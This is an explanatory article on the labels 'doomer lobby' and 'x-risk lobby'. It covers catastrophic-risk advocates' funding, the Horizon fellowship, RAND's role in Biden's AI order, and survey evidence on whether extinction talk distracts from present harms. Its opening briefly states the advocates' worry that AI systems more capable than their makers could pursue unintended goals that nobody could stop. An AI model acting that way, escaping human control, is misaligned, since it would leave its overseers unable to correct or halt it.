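# "Doomer lobby" and "x-risk lobby": the labels, the charges behind them and the replies

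## What the labels mean and whom they fit

"Doomer lobby" and "x-risk lobby" are hostile or journalistic names for the donors, policy groups and fellows who urge governments to guard against catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. A neutral name for them is catastrophic-risk advocates. They worry about existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They argue that AI could cause this if people used it to make biological weapons or wage cyberwar, or if systems more capable than their makers pursued unintended goals and nobody could stop them.

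Many of the advocates have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Part of the movement later gave priority to AI, reasoning that the safety of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. The advocates' largest funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife,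 Cari Tuna.

A funder of this kind mostly pays other bodies to do the work. Think tanks such as the RAND Corporation publish research and advise officials. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays or arranges their salaries. Registered lobby groups send paid staff to argue for or against particular bills, and disclose that they do. Campaign groups try to influence the public through protests, petitions and statements. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The advocates' opponents use the same methods. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes rival super PACs with corporate funding, among them Leading the Future, whose main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz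 and OpenAI's president.

### Two meanings of "doomer", two of "lobby"

In its narrower use, "doomer" means someone who believes that advanced AI may well destroy humanity. People in the field hold this belief to different degrees and express it as a probability, nicknamed "P(doom)". The Daily Beast, in a 2024 attack on effective altruists' influence in Washington, called the safety researcher Paul Christiano a leading doomer for putting the odds at about 50 percent. The same article put the estimate of Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, at 15 percent. Hardly anyone calls Khan a doomer, though a 15 percent chance of extinction would justify a good deal of regulation.

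In its wider use, "doomer" describes a position on policy. Fortune (2026) defined the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. Because this definition is limited to unconstrained AI, it includes people who expect AI to do great good under sensible rules but net harm without them, whatever they think about extinction.

"Lobby" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. The narrow one is registered lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people whose paid work for a client includes more than one contact with officials on matters such as legislation, and who spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. In everyday speech, a lobby is any organised interest that pushes for a policy, such as "the farm lobby", and its research, fellowships and advertising all count as lobbying. The Dossier's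 *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* uses the everyday meaning when it describes Moskovitz's money as supporting "policy shops that lobby for control".

The phrase "doomer lobby" can make a true sentence misleading. "The doomer lobby has spent hundreds of millions of dollars" is about right if a lobby is any organised influence. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants in the field at $330 million by 2023. But a listener may well assume the money went to lobbyists, when it paid for, among other things, the training of young researchers, conferences, academic work and fellowships. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists only in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of that year. The confusion can also help the advocates. In mid-2023 the Center for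 AI Safety could have said truthfully that it had no registered lobbyists, and a listener might have concluded that it was not trying to influence policy.

### Who uses which name

The exact phrases "doomer lobby" and "x-risk lobby" are rare in print. Writers tend to use longer or more colourful variants, and their choice often reflects their criticism of the advocates.

Journalists and bloggers have used different labels. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* criticized a media panic in 2023 and called it "AI Doomerism". That October, Politico wrote of a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington, which Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, retold as a story of covert influence. By early 2024 Politico was using "doomsayers" in a story about the two newly registered groups, which The Living Library excerpted as *AI doomsayers funded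 by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. The headline of Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published that September, named a company and did not mention doom.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it, apply the labels most broadly. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* cites a venture capitalist's manifesto that puts "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under a single heading. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, was using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" by November 2025. Looking back on 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "very well-respected people" had done damage with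 a "doomer narrative", TechSpot reported. In the same interview, according to Gizmodo, he asked why such people were urging governments to make rules that would "suffocate startups".

Civil-society critics make the opposite complaint, that companies face too few rules. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI firms with the cigarette makers of the 1950s. The cigarette makers responded to unfavorable evidence by spreading doubt, and he argues that AI firms flood the debate with possible future dangers. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, uses no hostile label and writes of "AI Safety advocates". He asks why, if they think the danger is real, they will not give up some of their other preferences to avert it.

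Who counts as a "doomer" depends on who is speaking. A critic who cares mainly about biased algorithms uses the word for a rival camp, but an accelerationist may apply it to that critic too. For example, the digital rights group Fight for the Future runs prominent campaigns against surveillance and military uses of AI. In September 2026, its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* observed that doomerism was "going mainstream" and expressed deep distrust of the industry's leaders, but still demanded strict regulation. That makes the group a doomer organisation in the policy sense of the term.

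### Five hard cases

Suppose a Horizon fellow knows a great deal about computer chips, works in a senator's office and has no view on extinction. The fellow is not a doomer by belief, and is one by policy only if he or she favours safety rules. The fellow is not a registered lobbyist either. The work is for the senator, and Lazzaro explains that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows nonprofits to cover such salaries. This is still organised influence, because a donor chose to put AI specialists in government rather than, say, experts on farm policy. It is fair to question the donor and the programme about that choice, but one can infer little about the fellow from it.

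A RAND analyst is in a similar position, one step further from the legislators. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI that year, so it has influence. The Daily Beast linked RAND to "AI doom narratives", citing that funding and the effective altruists in its leadership. But a given analyst's beliefs can't be inferred from RAND's funding or leadership, and writing a report for officials is not registered lobbying.

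The label "doomer lobby" best fits a registered lobbyist for the Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. "Lobby" is literally true in this case. "Doomer" is true in the policy sense, but whether the lobbyist also thinks extinction is likely is uncertain. The Center is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the leading AI companies signed it, and people can do so without thinking extinction is likely.

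Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and the heads of both companies warned loudly of danger in September 2026. Both companies also lobby in the legal sense, on a much larger scale than the two nonprofits did in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that each spent millions in the first quarter of 2026, a new high for both. It is harder to say whether "doomer" fits. A firm that fears catastrophe and builds the technology anyway may think that careful developers should get there first, or it may want rules that hurt its rivals, which is the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI is hard to fit under any label because its chief executive warns of the danger while its president finances a super PAC that Anthropic's allies oppose.

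Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is an example of how broadly the word can be applied. In September 2025 he proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Congressional Record (2025) lists the Democrat Elizabeth Warren as his partner. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that a chip maker seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to a buyer in China, or another country of concern, would first have had to offer them to American customers. It could then have exported any chips they did not want, as long as foreign buyers got no better price.

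Nvidia replied that the bill would restrict competition "in trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* reports that the company called an earlier policy, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, "doomer science fiction" that nobody should revive. That rule had required licences for high-end chips and capped the computing power foreign buyers could get. Nvidia did not apply the label directly to Banks, but it linked the new bill to the label by warning that the bill would have similar effects.

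Banks's own case for the act was about competition with China, not extinction. In a release from his office, *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), he said the act "helps America beat China in the artificial intelligence race". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigned for the act, likewise cited scarce chips and national security. Banks is therefore not a doomer by belief, and barely one by policy, because he wants the United States to win a race that many catastrophic-risk advocates would like to slow. He is also not a lobbyist in any sense. He is a senator whom lobbyists try to influence, and he told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" against him.

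The association with doomers had some basis, since the policy lead of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund publicly defended the act, calling it essentially "America First, for AI". But a bill can attract supporters who do not share its sponsor's reasons, and this one had co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate passed it in October as part of the defence bill, over Sacks's objections. Congress then left it out of the final text, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) counted as a win for Nvidia. Banks returned in July 2026 with another chip-export measure, which went into the Senate's next defence bill, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

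### What to call them instead

The advocates mostly say that they work on "AI safety". They object to "doomer" because it treats their warning of a disaster as a prediction that it will happen. Someone who spends a career trying to prevent a disaster presumably thinks it can be prevented.

They also object to being treated as one body. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes "organized and well-funded movements to lobby for regulation", with members in key posts in the American and British governments. In a discussion of the article on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader called talk of a single doomer movement a rhetorical trick. The advocates do disagree with one another. Campos and Schiff describe some who regard OpenAI and Anthropic as more careful than their competitors, and others who blame both firms for speeding up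 the race. Some want a pause in development, while others hope to use advanced models to automate safety research. They are still divided over a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. They also disagree about tactics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one writer argued that going to the Biden administration behind legislators' backs had hurt the chances of passing stronger laws.

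Reputation may also affect what people call themselves. The Daily Beast suggested that many avoid the EA label because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his fraud conviction. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, although Time found that the company's early staff and funders had deep EA ties.

Those ties are the best argument for having some collective name. Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn have funded much of the field, and both invested early in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Staff also move between organisations in the field. Dario Amodei and Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI before Amodei left to found Anthropic and Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. When several organisations with the same donor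 and overlapping alumni give Congress the same advice, a legislator has reason not to count each one as an independent opinion, and needs some word for the group to do that.

Campos and Schiff offer an unwieldy but useful term, the "AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector". It covers the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme risks from AI "through and with private philanthropy". Campos founded an AI-risk nonprofit, so this is partly an insider's account. The two begin their history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to the dangers in 2005. Large donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy started its own AI programme a year later. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, much of the sector's attention moved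 from technical research to policy.

They exclude the AI ethics movement, which focuses on bias, transparency and power, but concede that the two camps share many goals and that any such division misdescribes some people. They also find that the sector depends on a few rich donors and has few ordinary members, which gives some support to critics who call it a lobby rather than a movement.

The definition depends on purpose and money, so readers can apply it without guessing at anyone's private beliefs. It covers the Center for AI Safety's lobbyist but not Banks. Anthropic is a borderline case because it drew early money and staff from the sector but also has its own business to protect.

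## What Politico reported in 2023 and 2024

The charge that catastrophic-risk advocates gained their influence out of public view rests largely on six articles in Politico. Laurie Clarke wrote the earliest, about London, in September 2023. Brendan Bordelon wrote the other five, about Washington, between October 2023 and March 2024. Hardly anyone disputes the payments and jobs that the two reporters documented, but people disagree about what the money bought, and much of the reporting on that point consists of critics' opinions.

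### London, September 2023

Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* came out on 14 September, seven weeks before Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted a summit on AI safety. She connected his new interest in extreme risks with people close to effective altruism. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Paul Christiano sat on the government's AI taskforce and that the government had made his Alignment Research Center a technical partner for the summit. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, advised the centre. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed to a connection with the AI company DeepMind. Another Sunak adviser, Matt Clifford, was on leave from the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, whose backers included DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

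These ties show that the advisers had access, but not that they changed Sunak's mind or formed one group, since Clifford's link was to the founders of an AI company rather than to Open Philanthropy. Access is also compatible with more than one policy. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The New Statesman (2026) reports that in November 2024 he was the guest at a cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's ministers, short of money, agreed on their own commitment to AI.

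### The Horizon fellows, October 2023

Bordelon's first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared in Politico on 13 October 2023. It traced money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to congressional staff. Their grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of Horizon fellows.

Bordelon counted more than a dozen such fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, to lead on AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to require companies to get a licence for work on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked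 for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

The fellowship was cheap compared with Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks, as the sums in Bordelon's article show.

| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy | What they paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | The first group of fellows |
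| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million in May 2023 | Biosecurity research |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 | Almost the whole of the centre's budget |

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both of its grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. CSET and RAND told Bordelon that donors had no say in their findings.

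On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

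That is a fair reason not to publish a draft, but 40 staffers had already seen this one. The idea itself was public, because Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott sent his email the same month Open Philanthropy made its first grant of the year to RAND. Bordelon noted the timing but produced no evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked for the plan, and Hiday denied that the money had affected RAND's recommendations.

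Bordelon also found a change in how the fellowship described its applicants. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's web page on the fellowship did not include the wording about shared interests. Horizon may have changed its criteria when it became independent, or only its description of them. Either way, the funder started the programme with its own concerns in mind, which casts some doubt on the later assurance that nobody screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk.

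### RAND and the executive order, December 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. Days before the signing, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping with the order. A RAND spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations on some provisions. But in mid-December Bordelon's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* reported that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, set out the article's findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

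Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. The overlap fits Bordelon's account, though it could also have arisen if officials and RAND had been discussing the same ideas for months. In the same letter, Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if Bordelon's reporting about his staff is correct.

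This is the best-documented case of the network's influence on a government rule. The officials who received RAND's drafts knew who had written them and could reject them, but members of the public who read the finished order had no way to tell that RAND had written drafts for it.

Staff also moved from these think tanks into government. Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy in the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules, that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that presidents of both parties had hired AI experts this way.

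Bordelon's other December article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (Bordelon, 2023), was about culture as much as money. Critics in the article call effective altruism a cult and its arrival in Washington an "epic infiltration". Bordelon described a house where young effective altruists lived together, and noted that most members of the movement were white and many came from privileged backgrounds. These details are little evidence of whether the movement's policies are sound or its funding improper.

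A complaint from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, deserves more weight. She said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2016, and that none of the funding was for studying existential risks. If Connell is right, a large funder can shape research without giving instructions, because its grantees guess what it wants. Publishing a list of grants would not reveal this kind of influence. Several other critics asked Bordelon not to name them because they feared losing funding from the same donors.

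The article also contains signs that the advocates were less powerful than their critics feared. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that they were struggling in Washington because they asked for huge changes instead of modest, concrete ones. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download. Lieu was noncommittal and said afterwards that he wasn't sure AI posed threats on that scale.

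### Registered lobbyists and a $660 million gift

Meanwhile the advocates had begun to lobby in the legal sense. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported in October 2023 that the Center for AI Safety had registered its first federal lobbyist. It also described several new groups that were funded in different ways. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received funding from a grantee of Open Philanthropy. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had already met two dozen lawmakers, got its first money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

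Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* appeared on 23 February 2024. The Center for AI Policy wanted to make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for high-risk systems, and let regulators pause AI projects in an emergency. Critics told Bordelon that such campaigns were a smokescreen. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, replied that the risks were still neglected and that AI was developing faster than efforts to deal with them.

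The two centres together spent a little under $200,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. According to Lazzaro, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. Registered lobbying was therefore a very small part of the advocates' influence, and the most open part. By May 2024 Politico was reporting on the success of the advocates' opponents, under the headline *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

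Bordelon's March 2024 article, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, covered a far larger sum, which the Future of Life Institute had received in 2021 as a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The gift was about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk in total up to 2023. The gift could fund campaigning for a long time, but it was not a lobbying budget, and most of its possible uses would not appear in a lobbying disclosure.

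### Brussels

The Future of Life Institute also campaigned in Brussels, where much less is on the public record than in Washington. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, so it largely left out general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which have no single intended use. The institute wanted the law to put duties on the developers of these models, not only on the companies that build products with them.

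In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French AI company Mistral also opposed binding rules. The final Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". This is close to what the institute had sought, but many members of the European Parliament wanted something similar, and ChatGPT's release midway through the negotiations made the gap in the draft hard to ignore.

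The EU Transparency Register, where interest groups declare themselves, lists the institute but does not show what it spent on the Act, because groups that do not represent commercial interests declare their total budget and main funders but need not give a separate figure for lobbying. Some civil-society groups resent the advocates' wealth. AlgorithmWatch, which works on the present-day effects of AI, has complained in a position paper that effective altruism and the related school of longtermism receive "outsized resources". The complaint is general, and AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously.

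### Was the influence hidden?

Critics argued from the Washington articles that Open Philanthropy wants particular policies and pays for staff who help to write the law. Because legislators and the public do not know this, they said, its influence escapes the scrutiny that lobbying receives. "It's all kind of hidden," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico.

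Open Philanthropy has never hidden that it wants governments to guard against catastrophe. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, replied only that it also funds many people in AI policy who do not share that concern. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, denied that the fellowship had policy goals. He said it did not send fellows to particular offices, and he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that Horizon turns down donors who want specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot may well be right about how Horizon operates, but Open Philanthropy may still have had a policy reason for funding it, because a donor who believes the danger is real can expect people who understand AI to notice it without prompting.

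It is less clear how much the fellows helped to write law. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would draft legislation and educate members of Congress, and photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. The offices mostly described smaller roles. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said his fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. The fellows clearly took part in legislative work, but Bordelon did not identify any provision that one of them had written or changed.

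The claim that nobody knew is the weakest part of the argument. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, and Bordelon used the list. Congressional offices interviewed fellows before taking them on, so they knew Horizon was involved. They may not have asked who funded Horizon, though, and a voter reading about a bill would hardly have thought to check. Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from it.

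Tax filings later showed $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $17.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from donors the filings do not name. The original source of more than half the recorded money is therefore not public.

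Two ethics specialists objected to the arrangement on different grounds. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, and asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that looked independent. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised an objection that disclosure would not resolve. He thought a fellow should not work on any issue where the funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which its backers might gain. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine called the idea that Open Philanthropy or its grantees acted for financial gain "misguided".

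Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional fellows, among them TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress has placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill, 30 of whom became full-time staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The American Nuclear Society is a closer parallel. Its fellows contributed to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear energy, as the society proudly recounts in *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* (American Nuclear Society, 2026). In a comparable arrangement, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt indirectly paid some science-policy staff in the Biden White House. Winters criticised that arrangement in *Playing Both Sides* (2022), in much the same terms that Bordelon's sources later used about Horizon.

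Horizon's model is common in Washington, and Stretton's rule would end much more than Horizon. It would stop a nuclear engineer paid by the nuclear society from working on nuclear law. But the funding in 2023 was unusually concentrated. One donor had launched the fellowship and was also paying for much of the think-tank research that fellows and their bosses were likely to consult.

The evidence supports the claims that Open Philanthropy had policy aims and that its money placed people close to the drafting of laws. It supports only a weaker version of the critics' charge of secrecy. Much of the information was public but scattered, nobody had to disclose it in one place, and few people outside the field had looked. Scrutiny followed once Politico had brought the information together, and in 2024 Cruz wrote to several federal agencies about AI fellows whose salaries came from outside the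 government.

### Horizon and the Center for AI Policy by 2026

Horizon survived the publicity and the change of president. It has placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation has taken fellows too. One fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studied them at the Commerce Department, and both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, also hosted a fellow. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Someone close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays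 against the apocalyptic arguments.

Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, after counting more than 50 placements. Every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon sees such careers as the programme's purpose, while its critics see them as a way for the funder's influence to outlast the fellowship. In 2026 the Horizon Fellowship was recruiting for jobs starting in 2027, at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. It listed the White House and the Department of War (the Defense Department) among its past hosts.

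Politico introduced the Center for AI Policy to its readers as a lobby group with billionaires behind it. About a year later, the centre ran out of money. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on a forum for effective altruists, writing that the usual donors would not fund the centre and that it would have to close within 30 days. It closed after holding, by its own count, more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Former staff blamed their own hiring mistakes as well as funders who preferred research to advocacy.

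## Do the advocates distract from present harms or protect large AI companies?

Critics also say that catastrophic-risk advocates' warnings about extinction draw legislators' attention away from harms that AI already causes, and that the rules these advocates want would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Many critics make both charges, but either could be true without the other.

### Distraction

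Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the Senate's closed forum on AI in September 2023. She told Politico that the focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. The argument has three steps, each open to objection.

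1. Legislators have little attention to spare for AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said there was a sense in Washington that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks while they consider other effects of AI. That is a good answer for a think tank, which can hire a second team, but a weaker one for a Senate committee. A better answer for Congress is that its attention can grow. Senators who take up AI because it frightens them may go on to discuss bias.

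2. The advocates turn that attention to extinction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, wrote in 2025 that existential concerns took centre stage in 2023 and "often eclipsed" material harms in policy fights. But plenty of politicians resisted. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used a speech alongside Sunak's summit to insist that harms already under way also demanded action. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them crowd out problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

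3. Rules on bias, privacy and labour therefore lose out. To show this, critics would need to point to a rule that would otherwise have passed, and they have not done so. Congress was failing to pass a general privacy law long before ChatGPT appeared. President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose section on powerful models RAND helped to draft, is evidence against the claim. AI Now itself counts the order as a "bright spot", because it gave officials ways to hold companies accountable through the government's own use and purchase of AI.

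It is easier to show that groups focused on present harms had less money than to show that they lost any law as a result. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said that this loose alliance was outmatched by a richer and "much more coordinated" network. But Open Philanthropy's money probably would not have gone to her allies otherwise, since its other main causes were global health and animal welfare.

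AlgorithmWatch has a more basic reason to doubt that the two concerns can coexist. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that longtermists multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, and that no present harm can outweigh the result. A funder who reasons this way could sincerely care about biased algorithms and still never give them priority.

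This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on that multiplication, but many advocates don't need to. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10 percent. If he is right, the danger is urgent even if future generations count for nothing, so the disagreement with him is about the number. Loi and colleagues also give longtermists a reason to care about present harms. They argue that violations of rights can weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to respond to an existential threat.

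### What the survey experiments found

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

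Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing similar across topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

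The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability of causing it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge held for the public, the same headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how ratings of those harms changed compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

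| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted p below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. The sixth, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, just missed significance. It suggests that people who have read about extinction may think a biased algorithm matters less by comparison, but it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group in that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

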